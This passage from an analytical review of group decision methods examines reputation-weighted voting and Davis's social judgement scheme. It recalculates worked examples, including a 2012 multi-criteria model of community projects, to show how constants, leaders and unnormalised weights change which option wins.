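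Song and Barber describe a different remedy, a system by Rezvani and Rezvani that needs no trusted users and gives less weight to raters who often deviate from the others. This should work against a small number of people posting fake reviews. But if Chloe is the only one who checked Dana's calculations and found a serious error, the system would treat her low rating as a sign that she is unreliable.

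### Reputation as a member weight

The simplest way to use reputation in a group decision is to weight each member by their reputation score divided by the group's total. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a score of 0.80 and Chloe has 0.50. Their weights are then 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. X gets 0.56 and Y gets 0.59, so Y wins, although X won under the plain mean. Chloe has lost influence only because nobody has rated her yet.

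The thesis *Multi stakeholder Consensus Decision Making Framework Based on Trust and Risk* (2019) quotes the usual argument that trust is a reliable source of weights because it can draw on the history of an expert's actions. However, the reliability of these weights depends on what that history contains.

In *A reputation-based trust evaluation model in group decision-making framework*, You, Hou and Chiclana (2024) object that earlier models assumed members' trust ratings were honest and fair. Their model first measures credibility and filters out malicious experts. The remaining experts then give feedback on the quality of their interactions, and each expert's reputation depends on both the feedback they receive and the feedback they give. Counting the feedback experts give is an improvement, because rating others unfairly then hurts their own reputation. A good record requires good behaviour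 and honest rating over a long period.

You et al. tested the model in a simulation and found that it worked even when some experts were malicious. A simulation is a fair test of the filter because the researchers decide which experts are malicious and can check whether the model identifies them. But it can't show that the remaining experts deserve more weight on a particular question, such as one about bridges.

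### Electing a leading member

In the scheme by Tundjungsari and colleagues, the member with the highest reputation is elected "Supra Decision Maker", and the group compares everyone else's scores with hers. They cite earlier work by French and colleagues, in which the Supra Decision Maker observes how each person's views are drawn out and altruistically builds one analysis for the group. Unlike that observer, an elected member has her own scores and perhaps her own interests.

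The same researchers developed the idea in two papers. *A Reputation Based Trust Model to Seek Judgement* (Wardoyo, Istiyanto and Winarko, 2010) describes groups whose members range from novices to experts. A member who is unsure can ask an expert or the Supra Decision Maker, who chairs the group. In *Enhancing Participation Process in Public Decision Making with MCDA and Trust Modelling* (Tunjungsari, Istiyanto and colleagues, 2011), each participant's level of trust determines their role.

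A third paper, *E-Participation Modeling and Developing with Trust for Decision Making Supplement Purpose* (Tundjungsari, Istiyanto and colleagues, 2011), describes Par-GDSS, a web application built on these ideas. The application sorts citizens into four levels of trust, which determine what each of them can do in the system. Anyone can recommend anyone else, which the paper calls simple but the least reliable arrangement because recommenders don't have to prove anything. The 2019 thesis classifies the trust in the 2010 model as coming from direct interaction between participants, so a good record in this line of work means good standing with the people one has dealt with.

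Tunjungsari's (2012) dissertation, *Model Pengambilan Keputusan Partisipatoris untuk e-Participation dengan Pendekatan Sociotechnical*, reports that the prototype met its targets for functionality, usefulness, usability and user satisfaction under controlled conditions. However, users' satisfaction with a leader does not show that the leader's judgements are correct.

Choosing the person with the top score can also concentrate choices on one person. Kamvar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where 20 honest users always downloaded from the most reputable source available. Each successful download raised the source's reputation and brought it more downloads, until nearly everyone went to one user for any file that user had. A different user came out on top in each run. When users instead chose sources with a probability proportional to reputation, the busiest one handled only 8% of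 requests, and the system avoided fake files just as well.

An elected leader could benefit from the same feedback, because she gives the most advice, collects the most ratings and is therefore likely to win the next election. A group that uses reputation should probably weight its members in proportion to it, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, or at least exclude ratings earned as leader when the leader stands for re-election.

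### Newcomers

EigenTrust gives newcomers a reputation of zero, so that a cheat gains nothing by coming back under a new name. It picks a source with zero reputation 10% of the time so that newcomers can build up a record. The beta system starts newcomers higher, at 0.50, so a member with two good ratings out of five, whose score is 0.43, could raise it by rejoining under a new name.

Committee members can't easily change their names, so a committee can be generous to newcomers. It can also replace the uniform prior with what it knows about earlier newcomers. If about four in five of them turned out well, Dana could start with a = 4 and b = 1, which gives her 0.80, as if she already had three good ratings. The committee can do the equivalent of EigenTrust's 10% by asking her for estimates on a few small matters before an important decision. This is slower than trying out a file, but the group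 will learn something about Dana that it couldn't learn from her predecessors.

### Reputation carried from one subject to another

Reputation, like trust, depends on the subject, so a single overall score can be badly misleading. Suppose Ben has eight good ratings out of eight for cost estimates, but one good and three bad for judgements about safety. Combining all twelve ratings gives him a score of 0.71, which is far too high for safety, where his ratings alone give 0.33.

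*A Social Network for Societal-Scale Decision-Making Systems* proposes a separate set of trusted people for each subject, which here means a separate score for each factual criterion. The drawback is that 12 ratings spread over four criteria leave only three for each. As a compromise, the group can count ratings on other criteria for less, since the beta system lets ratings carry any weight. If Ben's cost ratings count a quarter as much as his safety ratings when the group judges his safety work, he has the equivalent of three good ratings and three bad ones, for a score of 0.50. The quarter is a guess, and the group should reduce it if people who are good on one criterion are no better than other people on the rest.

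### When nobody finds out who was right

The methods differ in what they count as a good record:

| Method | What goes into the score | What counts as a good record |
|---|---|---|
| Net count | Good ratings minus bad ones | Many satisfactory dealings |
| Beta system | Good and bad ratings, with older ones fading | Consistently satisfying others |
| EigenTrust | Good and bad downloads, weighted by the rater's reputation | Honesty in sharing files |
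| Rezvani and Rezvani's filter | Distance from other people's ratings | Agreement with the other raters |
| You and colleagues | Feedback received and given | Good conduct and honest ratings |
| Supra Decision Maker | Direct dealings and recommendations | Standing with other participants |

None of these schemes scores a member's judgements against the truth. EigenTrust comes closest, because a user who opens a file usually finds out at once whether it is genuine. Its ratings are based on thousands of such checks, so its scores depend on whether the files are actually genuine.

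A committee choosing a bridge has no such record. If it builds X, it will have to wait several years to learn what X cost, and some members will have left by then. It will never learn what Y would have cost, so it cannot check the estimates for Y made by Ana, who preferred that option. Members can rate only what they see, such as whether Ana prepares for meetings, explains herself clearly and is pleasant to work with. These ratings measure conduct or popularity, and no formula can turn them into a record of accuracy, even if it discounts old ratings or weights the raters.

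Using agreement with the group to fill the gap makes matters worse. On X, the plain mean is 0.60. Ben's 0.50 is closest to it and Chloe's 0.90 is farthest away, so Ben gets the best record and Chloe the worst. If X is really worth 0.90, Chloe gets the worst record even though she was the only member who was right. Ben then gets more weight at the next decision, which pulls the result towards his view and makes his record look even better.

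Even a committee that learns how its decisions turned out needs a long record to tell which members judge better. Suppose one member is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After five scored judgements each, the better member has a 64% chance of being ahead, a 21% chance of being tied and a 14% chance of being behind. It takes about 40 judgements each, or ten years at four decisions a year, before the expected difference between their scores is twice its standard error.

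The committee can build a record of its members' accuracy faster by scoring smaller judgements that it can check, such as estimates of the price of steel or the date when a contractor will finish. It can also ask questions whose answers the analyst already knows, as performance weighting does. Until it has such a record, ratings of conduct are a good reason to exclude someone who lies about the figures, but not to give Ben's estimate of a bridge's cost more weight than Chloe's.

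## The social judgement scheme: weights from closeness of opinion

James Davis's social judgement scheme uses only the members' judgements on the question at hand, so a committee can apply it without a useful record of its members' accuracy. Davis designed it to predict the figure a group will settle on when its members have to agree on a quantity, such as a budget or an award of damages. It extends his 1973 work on how groups choose from a fixed list of options. According to Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, a major finding of that research is that people whose preferences resemble the others' have far more influence on the decision than people with extreme preferences.

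### The formula

The scheme first turns the distance between every two members into a similarity, which is 1 if they agree exactly and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A member's raw weight is the sum of their similarities to the others. Dividing the raw weights by their total makes them add up to 1, and the group's judgement is the weighted mean. If member i's judgement is x, then

$$r_i=\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-k|x_i-x_j|},\qquad w_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_m r_m},\qquad G=\sum_i w_i\,x_i$$

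where k is a positive constant that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For alternative X with k = 1, the similarity is 0.905 between Ana and Ben, 0.607 between Ana and Chloe, and 0.670 between Ben and Chloe.

| Member | Score for X | Raw weight | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | 1.511 | 0.346 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 1.575 | 0.361 |
| Chloe | 0.90 | 1.277 | 0.293 |

The group's value for X is 0.582, compared with a plain mean of 0.600. Y gets 0.590, so Y wins by 0.008, whereas X won by 0.010 under the plain mean.

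The exponential discount is mild on a scale from 0 to 1 with k = 1. Two members at opposite ends still have a similarity of 0.37, and every member of a group of three gets a weight of at least 0.21. Each similarity counts equally for both members of the pair, so no member can have more than half the total weight, however large the group is. Under repeated averaging, by contrast, Ana could push her weight towards 1 by overstating her trust in herself.

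### Setting the constant

The similarity depends on k times the distance, so changing the units changes the weights unless k is rescaled to match. Suppose the three members score X out of 100, as 40, 50 and 90, and the analyst keeps k at 1. Ana and Ben are now 10 apart instead of 0.10, and their similarity is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Chloe's similarity to Ben is e⁻⁴⁰, about ten trillion times smaller. Ana and Ben each get about half the weight, Chloe gets almost none, and the result is about 45.

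| k for scores from 0 to 1 | Equivalent k for scores from 0 to 100 | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Group value for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.346 | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.418 | 0.450 | 0.132 | 0.511 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.032 | 0.465 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.450 |

The scheme ranges from the plain mean at one end of the table to the average of the two members with the closest opinions at the other. An analyst who doesn't think about units could get either result by accident.

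Huang notes in *Dynamic Social Judgment Scheme (DSJS) with Information Lag* that practical applications have set the constant k at 1. Pape also sets it at 1, for scores from 0 to 100. In one of his illustrations, three participants give an option 6, 68 and 94 points on a criterion, and Pape uses the median, 68. With k = 1, the scheme would divide the weight between the two higher scores and return 81, although two of the three participants scored the option lower than that. With k = 0.01, it would return 60, compared with a mean of 56.

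A large k can even give outliers most of the weight. Suppose five members score an option 20, 20, 50, 55 and 60. The last three scores are within 10 points of one another, and the median is 50. With k = 1, the two members who wrote 20 share 99% of the weight because their scores happen to match, and the group's score is 20.5. Such matches are common because people like round numbers.

Money makes the problem worse, because it has no natural maximum. If three jurors favour awards of $40,000, $50,000 and $90,000 and the analyst enters these figures with k = 1, most software will round every similarity to zero and then divide zero by zero. If the analyst enters them in millions of dollars, the jurors get almost equal weights. A report that the scheme fitted well with k = 1 therefore means little unless it gives the units.

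An easier way to choose k is to decide what distance h should halve the similarity, then set k = 0.69/h. If a group thinks a difference of 0.20 should halve the similarity, k is about 3.5. For scores out of 100, the same difference is 20 points and k is about 0.035. Researchers who want to predict what groups do can instead estimate k from earlier discussions.

### Committees, juries and policy allocations

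Researchers test the scheme by comparing the figure a group agrees on with the figure the formula gives for its members' own preferences. In *The committee charge, framing interpersonal agreement, and consensus models*, Davis, Zarnoth and colleagues (1997) had groups decide how much money to give to an AIDS education programme. The opening instructions directed some groups towards performing the task well and others towards relations between members, while a third set received neither instruction.

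Groups with either instruction gave less on average than groups without one, and groups generally gave less than people who worked alone. The scheme predicted the groups' figures accurately in all three conditions, but the plausible alternative models and baselines did not.

The formula could explain some of the gap between groups and individuals. If a few members want to give much more than the rest, discounting their views pulls the group's figure below the individual average. But the formula has no term for the instructions, so it predicts the same figure for two groups with the same preferences even if their instructions differed. Davis and colleagues attribute the effect of the instructions to social norms, which discussion strengthens and an instruction makes more prominent. The scheme can fit well within each condition without explaining why the conditions differ.

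People were more confident in the decision after a group discussion than after working alone, and those from task-oriented groups were the most confident. Nobody could check whether the amount was right, so a group's satisfaction with its result may not mean that the result is good.

Davis, Hulbert and colleagues (1997), in *The effects of group size and procedural influence on consensual judgments of quantity*, studied damage awards by mock civil juries. Varying group size is useful because the scheme gives a lone dissenter a smaller fraction of an equal share in a larger group. Suppose everyone else agrees exactly and the dissenter's similarity to them is 0.5. In a group of three, the dissenter's weight is 0.25, three-quarters of an equal share. In a group of 12 it is 0.045, little more than half an equal share. The plain mean gives the dissenter a full share in both. In a 1999 study that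 Huang cites among the scheme's tests, Hulbert and colleagues also used mock civil juries and looked at the amount of agreement required and the format of the information.

Nadler, Irwin and colleagues studied how order affects policy allocations by individuals and groups (*Order effects in individual and group policy allocations*, 2001). As with the instructions to committees, the formula can reflect order only if order changes the members' own preferences.

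Pape considers the experimental evidence for the scheme good, citing Davis and colleagues, Nadler and colleagues, a 2004 study by Bonner and colleagues and a 2002 study by Ohtsubo and colleagues. Davis co-authored the committee, jury and policy allocation studies, so the work by other teams is especially valuable. The scheme's predictions can also be hard to distinguish from the mean. For X, the scheme with k = 1 differs from the mean by only 0.018, and a group that rounds to the nearest 0.05 will answer 0.60 in either case. A convincing test needs many groups, or groups whose members' preferences are clearly lopsided.

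### Group polarization

Group polarization is a good test of the scheme because it involves lopsided preferences. Groups polarize when discussion moves them further in the direction that most members already favoured. Experiments on acceptable levels of risk, for example, have shown that discussion can make people willing to take more risk. If groups simply averaged their members' starting positions, their decisions would show no shift.

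The social judgement scheme can produce a shift without anyone offering a new argument. Suppose four members put the acceptable level of risk at 0.8 and a fifth puts it at 0.3. The mean is 0.70, but the scheme gives 0.73 with k = 1 and 0.79 with k = 5, because the cautious member's opinion is far from the others' and so gets less weight. The scheme also predicts when a group should become more moderate. If four members favour 0.6 and one favours 1.0, the group should end up below its mean of 0.68.

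Ohtsubo, Masuchi and Nakanishi tested the scheme in this setting in 2002, and Pape counts their study among those that support it. A shift towards the majority is good evidence against the plain mean but weaker evidence against the median. The median gives 0.80 in the first of these examples and 0.60 in the second, so it predicts shifts in the same directions as the scheme.

A newer model explains polarization using the group's communication network, which the scheme leaves out. In *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) predict a group's decision from this network and its members' starting preferences. They ran online discussions in which they varied the level of disagreement, the side of the policy question that members were on, and the structure of the network. The results matched their model qualitatively and quantitatively,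 and challenged existing theories of polarization. Davis's formula counts each member's distance from every other member, whether or not the two ever exchange a message. That is reasonable for six people around a table but much less so for a large online group.

### Other accounts of influence

Closeness predicts influence best when members have no way to show who is right, a condition Bonner and Baumann (2006) call low demonstrability in *Informational intra‐group influence*. In their three laboratory studies, estimates near the group's mean had extra influence when demonstrability was low. When it was high, small groups leaned towards the estimate closest to the truth, and larger groups towards members who were generally more accurate. Size probably matters because three people can examine every proposal, while a larger group may find it easier to work out whom to listen to.

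*Collective Estimation* (Bonner, Sillito and Baumann, 2007), a follow-up study, gave less support to closeness as a basis for weights. It compared 60 people working alone with 60 groups of six. Some received a frame of reference, meaning outside information that makes an estimate easier to defend, much as knowing the length of one bridge helps people to judge the length of another. Groups did better than individuals, and estimates were better with a frame of reference than without one.

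With a frame of reference, models that gave influence to accurate estimates or to expert members fitted best. Without one, the researchers had expected either closeness of opinion or extroversion to explain influence. Extroversion fitted best, even though these conditions should have suited the social judgement scheme. This doesn't overturn the studies of budgets and damages, where there is no correct answer, but low demonstrability alone does not guarantee that members with middle opinions will have the most influence.

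*The Distance-Exclusion Model of Quantitative Decisions Made by Groups* (Zarnoth, 1998) presents another rival model, designed for small groups of people with roughly equal status, such as managers setting a deadline. Paul Zarnoth, one of Davis's co-authors on the committee and jury studies, wrote it as a dissertation under Davis's supervision. He estimated the model's parameters, then tested a more specific version on two further sets of data, which guards against fitting a model to noise. The model worked best for important tasks without a demonstrably correct answer. If exclusion means dropping the farthest member and averaging the rest, the group's value for X would be 0.45, the same as in the social judgement scheme with a very large k.

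The geometric mean is a simpler alternative. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence* (2018), Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues asked 49 groups of three adolescents to estimate the number of sweets in a jar, first alone and then together. Discussion improved the estimate for 96 of the 147 participants. The geometric mean fitted the groups' answers best of the eight rules compared, which included the arithmetic mean, the median and the average of the highest and lowest estimates. Groups gave outliers less influence than the arithmetic mean would, but did not ignore them.

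Davis's scheme with a moderate k would also predict that last result. Ioannou and colleagues did not include the scheme among their eight rules, and their data would make it hard to distinguish from the geometric mean. When one person disagreed strongly, that person had usually guessed higher than the other two, and both rules discount a high outlier.

Low outliers would distinguish the scheme from the geometric mean. For Pape's scores of 6, 68 and 94, the plain mean is 56. The scheme with k = 0.01 gives 60, further from the outlier, while the geometric mean gives 34. The geometric mean heavily discounts only high extremes, although Pape describes it as sharing the scheme's heavy discount on extreme opinions. He says he knows of no research validating it as a predictor of consensus, although analysts often use it in the analytic hierarchy process. The sweets experiment provides some evidence,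 for a task in which the guesses were skewed.

| Work | Kind of judgement | What predicted the group's result best |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | Money for an AIDS education programme | Closeness to the other members |
| Bonner and Baumann | Estimates, low demonstrability | Closeness to the mean |
| Bonner and Baumann | Estimates, high demonstrability, small groups | Accuracy of the estimate |
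| Bonner and Baumann | Estimates, high demonstrability, larger groups | General accuracy of the member |
| Bonner and colleagues | Estimates by six people, with a frame of reference | Accuracy and expertise |
| Bonner and colleagues | Estimates by six people, without one | Extroversion |
| Ioannou and colleagues | Number of sweets, groups of three | Geometric mean |

The studies compared different sets of models, so the table cannot show that one rule beats all the others. It does suggest that the choice of model should depend on the task. A bridge committee faces both kinds of question. Its members could settle many arguments about cost by looking up invoices, but they have no such record of how much a bridge's appearance should matter.

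### What happens during the discussion

Even an accurate prediction of the final figure doesn't show how the group reached it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe settle on 0.58 for X. Chloe, who knows about safety, may have partly persuaded Ana, or all three may have split the difference because they wanted to finish. Crott, Werner and Hoffmann point out that researchers usually don't design decision schemes to describe or predict the process.

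Huang tried to add the process by applying Davis's formula repeatedly in a computer simulation. Three doughnut sellers adjust sweetness and price as new customer surveys come in. They also move towards one another's positions, but learn of them only after a one-minute delay. At first the sellers behave much as they would without the delay. After a few minutes their paths differ substantially, though the overall pattern stays similar to the original scheme's. The simulation shows that timing could matter in a model like this, but it used invented data and no real groups.

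Any weighted mean must also lie within the range of the individual scores, so if Ana, Ben and Chloe score X between 0.40 and 0.90, the group's value must be in that range too. Real groups sometimes agree on a score outside it. Pape describes a recruitment panel whose members all scored a candidate's personality too generously, realised during the discussion that it was a very poor fit, and agreed on a score outside the range of their individual ones. No choice of k could have predicted that score, because it came from something the members worked out together.

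### From prediction to rule

Several designers of multi-criteria methods, including Tundjungsari and colleagues, have used the scheme to set weights. The experiments don't support turning a prediction about groups into advice for them, because a model that predicts what groups do will also predict their mistakes. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, note that the most influential members of a freely interacting group are not always the most accurate, because influence comes from status or confidence. Similarly, the extroversion result is no reason for a committee to weight its members by their extroversion.

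The scheme might still be worth using to save time. If it reliably gives the figure that a group would reach after an hour's discussion, the group could skip the discussion. But the result would contain whatever errors the group would have made, and members would lose the chance to explain an unusual score.

A better argument for Davis's scheme applies when nobody can know which members are expert. Tindale and Winget report a 1998 result by Sorkin, West and Robinson that majority rules come very close to the best possible performance in that case. If all members are equally likely to be right and make their errors independently, several members with similar opinions are better evidence than one member with a distant opinion. This is a sound reason to be wary of a lone outlier, but it supports the median at least as much as Davis's scheme, and the median has no constant to set.

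Using the scheme as a rule also changes how people behave. Suppose the group announces that it will use k = 10, and Chloe thinks X is worth 0.90. If she reports 0.90, her weight is 0.03 and X gets 0.465. If she reports 0.60 instead, her weight rises to 0.29 and X gets 0.500, so she helps X by understating her opinion of it. Members with strong views have a reason to exaggerate under the plain mean, but a large k gives them a reason to pretend to be moderate, and the group then sees more agreement than there is.

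Displaying the calculated figure can also affect the group. Pape observed a workshop at the UK's National Audit Office where participants saw the median of their scores before discussing them and adopted it for 31 of 35 options. He attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A group that sees the scheme's output first may agree on it for the same reason, so its agreement would be poor evidence that the formula had found the right answer.

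### When discounting outliers helps

Whether to discount Chloe's 0.90 depends on why she is so far from the others. She may have misread the cost scale, which is easy to get backwards because a high score means a low cost in the bridge example. Chloe gave X 0.8 on cost, while Ana and Ben gave it 0.2 and 0.4. If she meant 0.2, her overall value for X should have been 0.60 and the plain mean 0.50. The plain mean of 0.600 is then 0.10 too high, and the scheme with k = 1 only lowers it to 0.582. With k = 10 the result is 0.465, which is closer, but the scheme discards Chloe's opinion on safety along with her mistake on cost. Asking her about the 0.8 would correct the mistake exactly and keep her opinion on safety.

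If Chloe is instead the only one who has read the safety inspection, the same formula removes the best information the group has. Groups already have trouble using information that only one member holds. *EBDM session4*, a set of course slides, summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, covering 65 studies and 3,189 groups. When members held different parts of the relevant information, groups were eight times less likely to find the solution than when everyone had all of it. Weighting by closeness would add to this problem, because a member who knows something the others don't is more likely to hold an opinion far from theirs.

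The scheme gives Chloe the same weight in both cases, because it uses only her distance from Ana (0.50) and from Ben (0.40). Suppose that X is worth either 0.45, because Chloe has made a mistake, or 0.90, because she is right. With k = 10, the scheme is almost exact in the first case and misses by 0.435 in the second, while the mean misses by 0.15 and 0.30. If a miss twice as large is twice as bad, the scheme is better as long as Chloe has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the mean is better once that chance exceeds 18%. The 18% threshold is probably more relevant for a bridge, where one serious misjudgement of safety does far more harm than several small ones.

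An outlier can also help the group without being right. If X is really worth 0.60, Ana and Ben are too low and Chloe is too high, but their errors cancel, so the plain mean is exactly correct. The scheme with k = 10 is then less accurate than Ben's own estimate.

Granovskiy (2015) modelled how people revise their guesses after seeing those of their peers, and showed how this can remove outlying wrong opinions from a group. The model predicts an improvement only if the members' initial guesses share a bias. If the guesses scatter evenly around the truth, the outliers on both sides largely cancel out anyway.

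The direction of the bias also matters. *Crowd control*, a study of how estimates change when people see those of others, notes that people tend to underestimate large quantities. One of its treatments showed participants only the estimates closest to the group's median, which removed extreme values, and another accounted for the tendency to underestimate. If everyone on a committee underestimates what a bridge will cost, the highest estimate may be the best one, but a rule that favours the middle would give it less weight.

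Pape gives three situations in which closeness is the wrong basis even for predicting a group's decision: when members with extreme views can plausibly show that they are right, when they have power over the others, and when the group recognises them as its experts. The first arose several times in the recruitment panel, whose three members were hiring a pricing analyst for an e-commerce company. They scored 40 applicants separately on five criteria and then had an hour to choose ten to interview. In these cases, one member had noticed an important detail in a CV, or knew a piece of software that the others didn't, and had given an extreme score. After discussion, the panel agreed on a score close to it and far from the prediction.

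The panel still used Davis's scheme, but only to decide which applicants to discuss. The software predicted the score members would agree on for each applicant and used these predictions to suggest whom to discuss next, but hid them to avoid influencing anyone. Members discussed applicants until it was clear who belonged in the top ten, without having to agree on all 40. A wrong prediction could waste a few minutes of the hour, but it could not override the judgement of the one member who had read the CV properly.

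## A social judgement scheme inside a multi-criteria decision

Pape's hiring panel used Davis's scheme only to choose which applicants to discuss. In 2012, Tundjungsari and colleagues made it part of the calculation that ranks the alternatives. They took their test of consensus from a 2007 model by Eklund, Rusinowska and de Swart, then added a leader whom the group elects for her reputation and an exponential discount based on Davis's. Their paper prints every score in its worked example, so anyone can recalculate the result under other rules and see which parts of the model affect it.

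### Three members and five projects

In the example, three members rank five community projects by urgency, impact on the community and the quality of the work plan. They score each project as very high (1), high (0.7), moderate (0.5) or low (0.3) on each criterion. Member 3 is the leader. The weighted sums of the scores give each member's overall value for each project:

| Project | Member 1 | Member 2 | Leader | Discount, member 1 | Discount, member 2 |
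|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.951 | 0.869 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.861 | 0.787 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.779 |

The discounts depend on the distance from the leader. The group requires a consensus level θ of 0.90, so a member can be up to 0.10 away from her at no cost. If d is the distance between member i and the leader on project a, the member's weight beyond that limit is

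$$w_i(a)=e^{-\theta\,\left(d_i(a)-(1-\theta)\right)}$$

and the group's value for the project is the sum of the members' values, each multiplied by its weight. The leader's weight is always 1. On project 2, member 2 is 0.59 away from her, which is 0.49 over the limit. The printed discount is e to the power −0.49, or 0.613, so member 2's 0.31 adds only 0.19 to the total.

Members pass the consensus test if they are within 0.10 of the leader on at least half of the projects, which here means three. Member 1 passes on projects 2, 4 and 5, but the last two are exactly at the limit, and a required level of 0.91 would have made member 1 revise. Member 2 passes only on project 4 and has to revise. The leader never has to revise, because her scores are kept fixed on the basis of her reputation.

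Member 2 then changes both scores and criterion weights. The group applies the discounts again and adds up the results:

| Project | Member 1 | Member 2, revised | Leader | Total with discounts | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2.08 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
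| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 1.90 |

Project 2 ranks first, followed by projects 1, 3, 5 and 4. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the same order, so the discounts did not change the final ranking.

### What changed the winner

Before the revision, project 1 led project 2 by 2.16 to 2.11 with equal weights and by 2.05 to 1.99 with the discounts. In the model as published, then, member 2's revision changed the winner, rather than the weighting.

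Member 2 revised both the criterion weights and the scores, but only the new scores changed which project won. If member 2 had changed only the criterion weights, project 1 would still have led by 2.31 to 2.26 with equal member weights. If member 2 had changed only the scores, project 2 would have won by 2.40 to 2.16. Member 2 first rated project 2 as moderate on urgency and impact and low on its work plan, then revised these ratings to very high, very high and moderate, the same as the leader's.

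The numbers can't show whether a real member would have made this change after learning something about the project or just to pass the consensus test. A group using the model should therefore ask member 2 why the scores changed before accepting them.

It's also doubtful whether the group reached the consensus it wanted. By the paper's formula, which uses the largest distance between any two members, the consensus level rises from 0.57 to 0.77, well short of 0.90. The group passes only under the more lenient rule about half the projects, and that rule compares members with the leader but not with each other. Members 1 and 2 still differ by 0.24 on project 1 and by 0.30 on project 5.

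On project 4, the revision even moves member 2 away from the leader, increasing the distance between them from 0.01 to 0.16. Member 2's scores for that project stay the same, and the whole change comes from the new criterion weights.

### Discounts that don't add up to 1

Davis divides the members' weights by their total, so discounting one member gives more weight to the others. The 2012 model leaves out this step. When it discounts member 2's low value for project 2, the other members' values gain no weight, so the project loses points. Member 2's dislike of the project counts against it twice, first as a low value and then as a discount on that value.

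Rescaling the discounts changes the result. These are the values for the two leading projects before the revision:

| Rule | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.720 | 0.703 |
| 2012 discounts, total divided by 3 | 0.683 | 0.663 |
| 2012 discounts, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.727 | 0.762 |
| Davis's scheme with k = 1 | 0.724 | 0.745 |
| Median | 0.750 | 0.900 |

With rescaled discounts, project 2 wins before anyone has revised anything. The finding that weighting did not change the winner therefore holds for the published formula but not for social weighting in general. Davis's scheme also puts project 2 ahead, so on these figures the 2012 model picks a different winner from the scheme it is based on. The median, which uses neither a leader nor a constant, favours project 2 by the largest margin.

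Omitting the step also penalises controversial projects. A project that all three members value at 0.60 gets a total of 1.80. If the leader values another project at 0.60 and the other two value it at 0.90 and 0.30, the mean is the same but the total is only 1.58. A group might want such a penalty, since a project that divides the community may be harder to carry out. But it should then say so, choose the size of the penalty deliberately, and measure disagreement between all the members. The 2012 discounts are based only on disagreement with the leader.

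### One number for two jobs

In the formula, θ sets both how far members can be from the leader before their weight is discounted and how fast the discount grows beyond that distance. A group may want to choose these separately, for example to allow only small differences but penalise larger ones gently, or the reverse. Since θ can't be above 1, the discount is always fairly mild. With θ at 0.90, a member at the opposite end of the scale from the leader still has a weight of 0.44.

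The printed discounts use a coefficient of 1 where the formula has 0.90. With 0.90, member 2's first discount on project 2 would be 0.643 instead of 0.613. The final totals would be 2.27, 2.70, 2.10, 1.35 and 1.83, so the error doesn't change their order here.

Before the revision, larger changes to the coefficient can change the ranking. If the limit stays at 0.10 and the discounts are not rescaled, project 2 overtakes project 1 once the coefficient passes about 2.8. With rescaling, this happens at about 0.3. After the revision, no positive coefficient changes the published ranking, because all three members value project 2 at 0.90.

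If the group doesn't rescale, a coefficient above 1 can also mean that a member who values a project more highly contributes less to the total. Suppose member 2 raises their value for project 4 from 0.60 to 0.80, while the leader values it at 0.44. With a coefficient of 2, member 2's contribution falls from 0.53 to 0.48. This can't happen with a coefficient of 1 or less, because values never exceed 1.

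### Criterion weights that don't add up to 1

Member 2's first set of criterion weights adds up to 0.7, member 1's to 0.9 and the leader's to 1. These unequal totals distort the distances that determine the discounts. Dividing each member's weights by their total raises member 2's first value for project 1 from 0.51 to 0.73, only 0.02 below the leader's. Nearly all of the disagreement that the model penalised on that project therefore came from the incomplete weights. On project 4, the same correction widens the gap between member 2 and the leader from 0.01 to 0.20, so their apparent agreement there was partly due to the incomplete weights.

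With this correction and equal member weights, project 1's lead before the revision grows from 0.05 to 0.14. If the group also rescales the discounts, project 2 leads by 0.819 to 0.818, which is practically a tie. These two seemingly minor bookkeeping errors therefore affect the initial winner as much as the choice between equal and social weights does. Software can prevent the first error by rejecting criterion weights that don't add up to 1. In the example, member 2's weights add up to 1 only in the revision, so part of the apparent change of mind is a correction.

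### A leader in place of a centre

Tundjungsari and colleagues describe Davis's scheme as giving members less weight the further their opinions are from the leader's. But his scheme has no leader. Its centre depends on the members' opinions and can be a different person for each alternative. In the 2012 model, the group appoints the centre in advance, and that person remains the centre even if she disagrees with everyone else.

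The difference is hard to see in the example because the leader is central. Before the revision, she holds the middle value on every project except project 5, where member 1 holds it, though she is tied on project 2. If the group had elected member 2 instead, the rescaled discounts would have favoured project 1 by 0.701 to 0.635. Members 1 and 3 would both have failed the consensus test and had to move towards member 2, even though they agreed exactly on project 2.

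Experiments on Davis's scheme tested whether people whose opinions are close to the others' have more influence. They didn't test whether a group moves towards a person it appointed for her reputation, so they can't justify this version. The 2012 paper cites that research as support, but its formula is closer to following a leader. The case for it depends on whether the leader judges projects well, and the example has no information about that.

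### Earlier use with ELECTRE TRI

Designers of multi-criteria methods had used Davis's scheme before. Pape mentions a 2006 system by Tsiporkova and Boeva, and Tundjungsari and colleagues say a 2007 paper combined the scheme with ELECTRE TRI. This method sorts alternatives into ordered categories instead of ranking them. A bank, for example, might sort loan applicants into "reject", "accept with conditions" and "accept".

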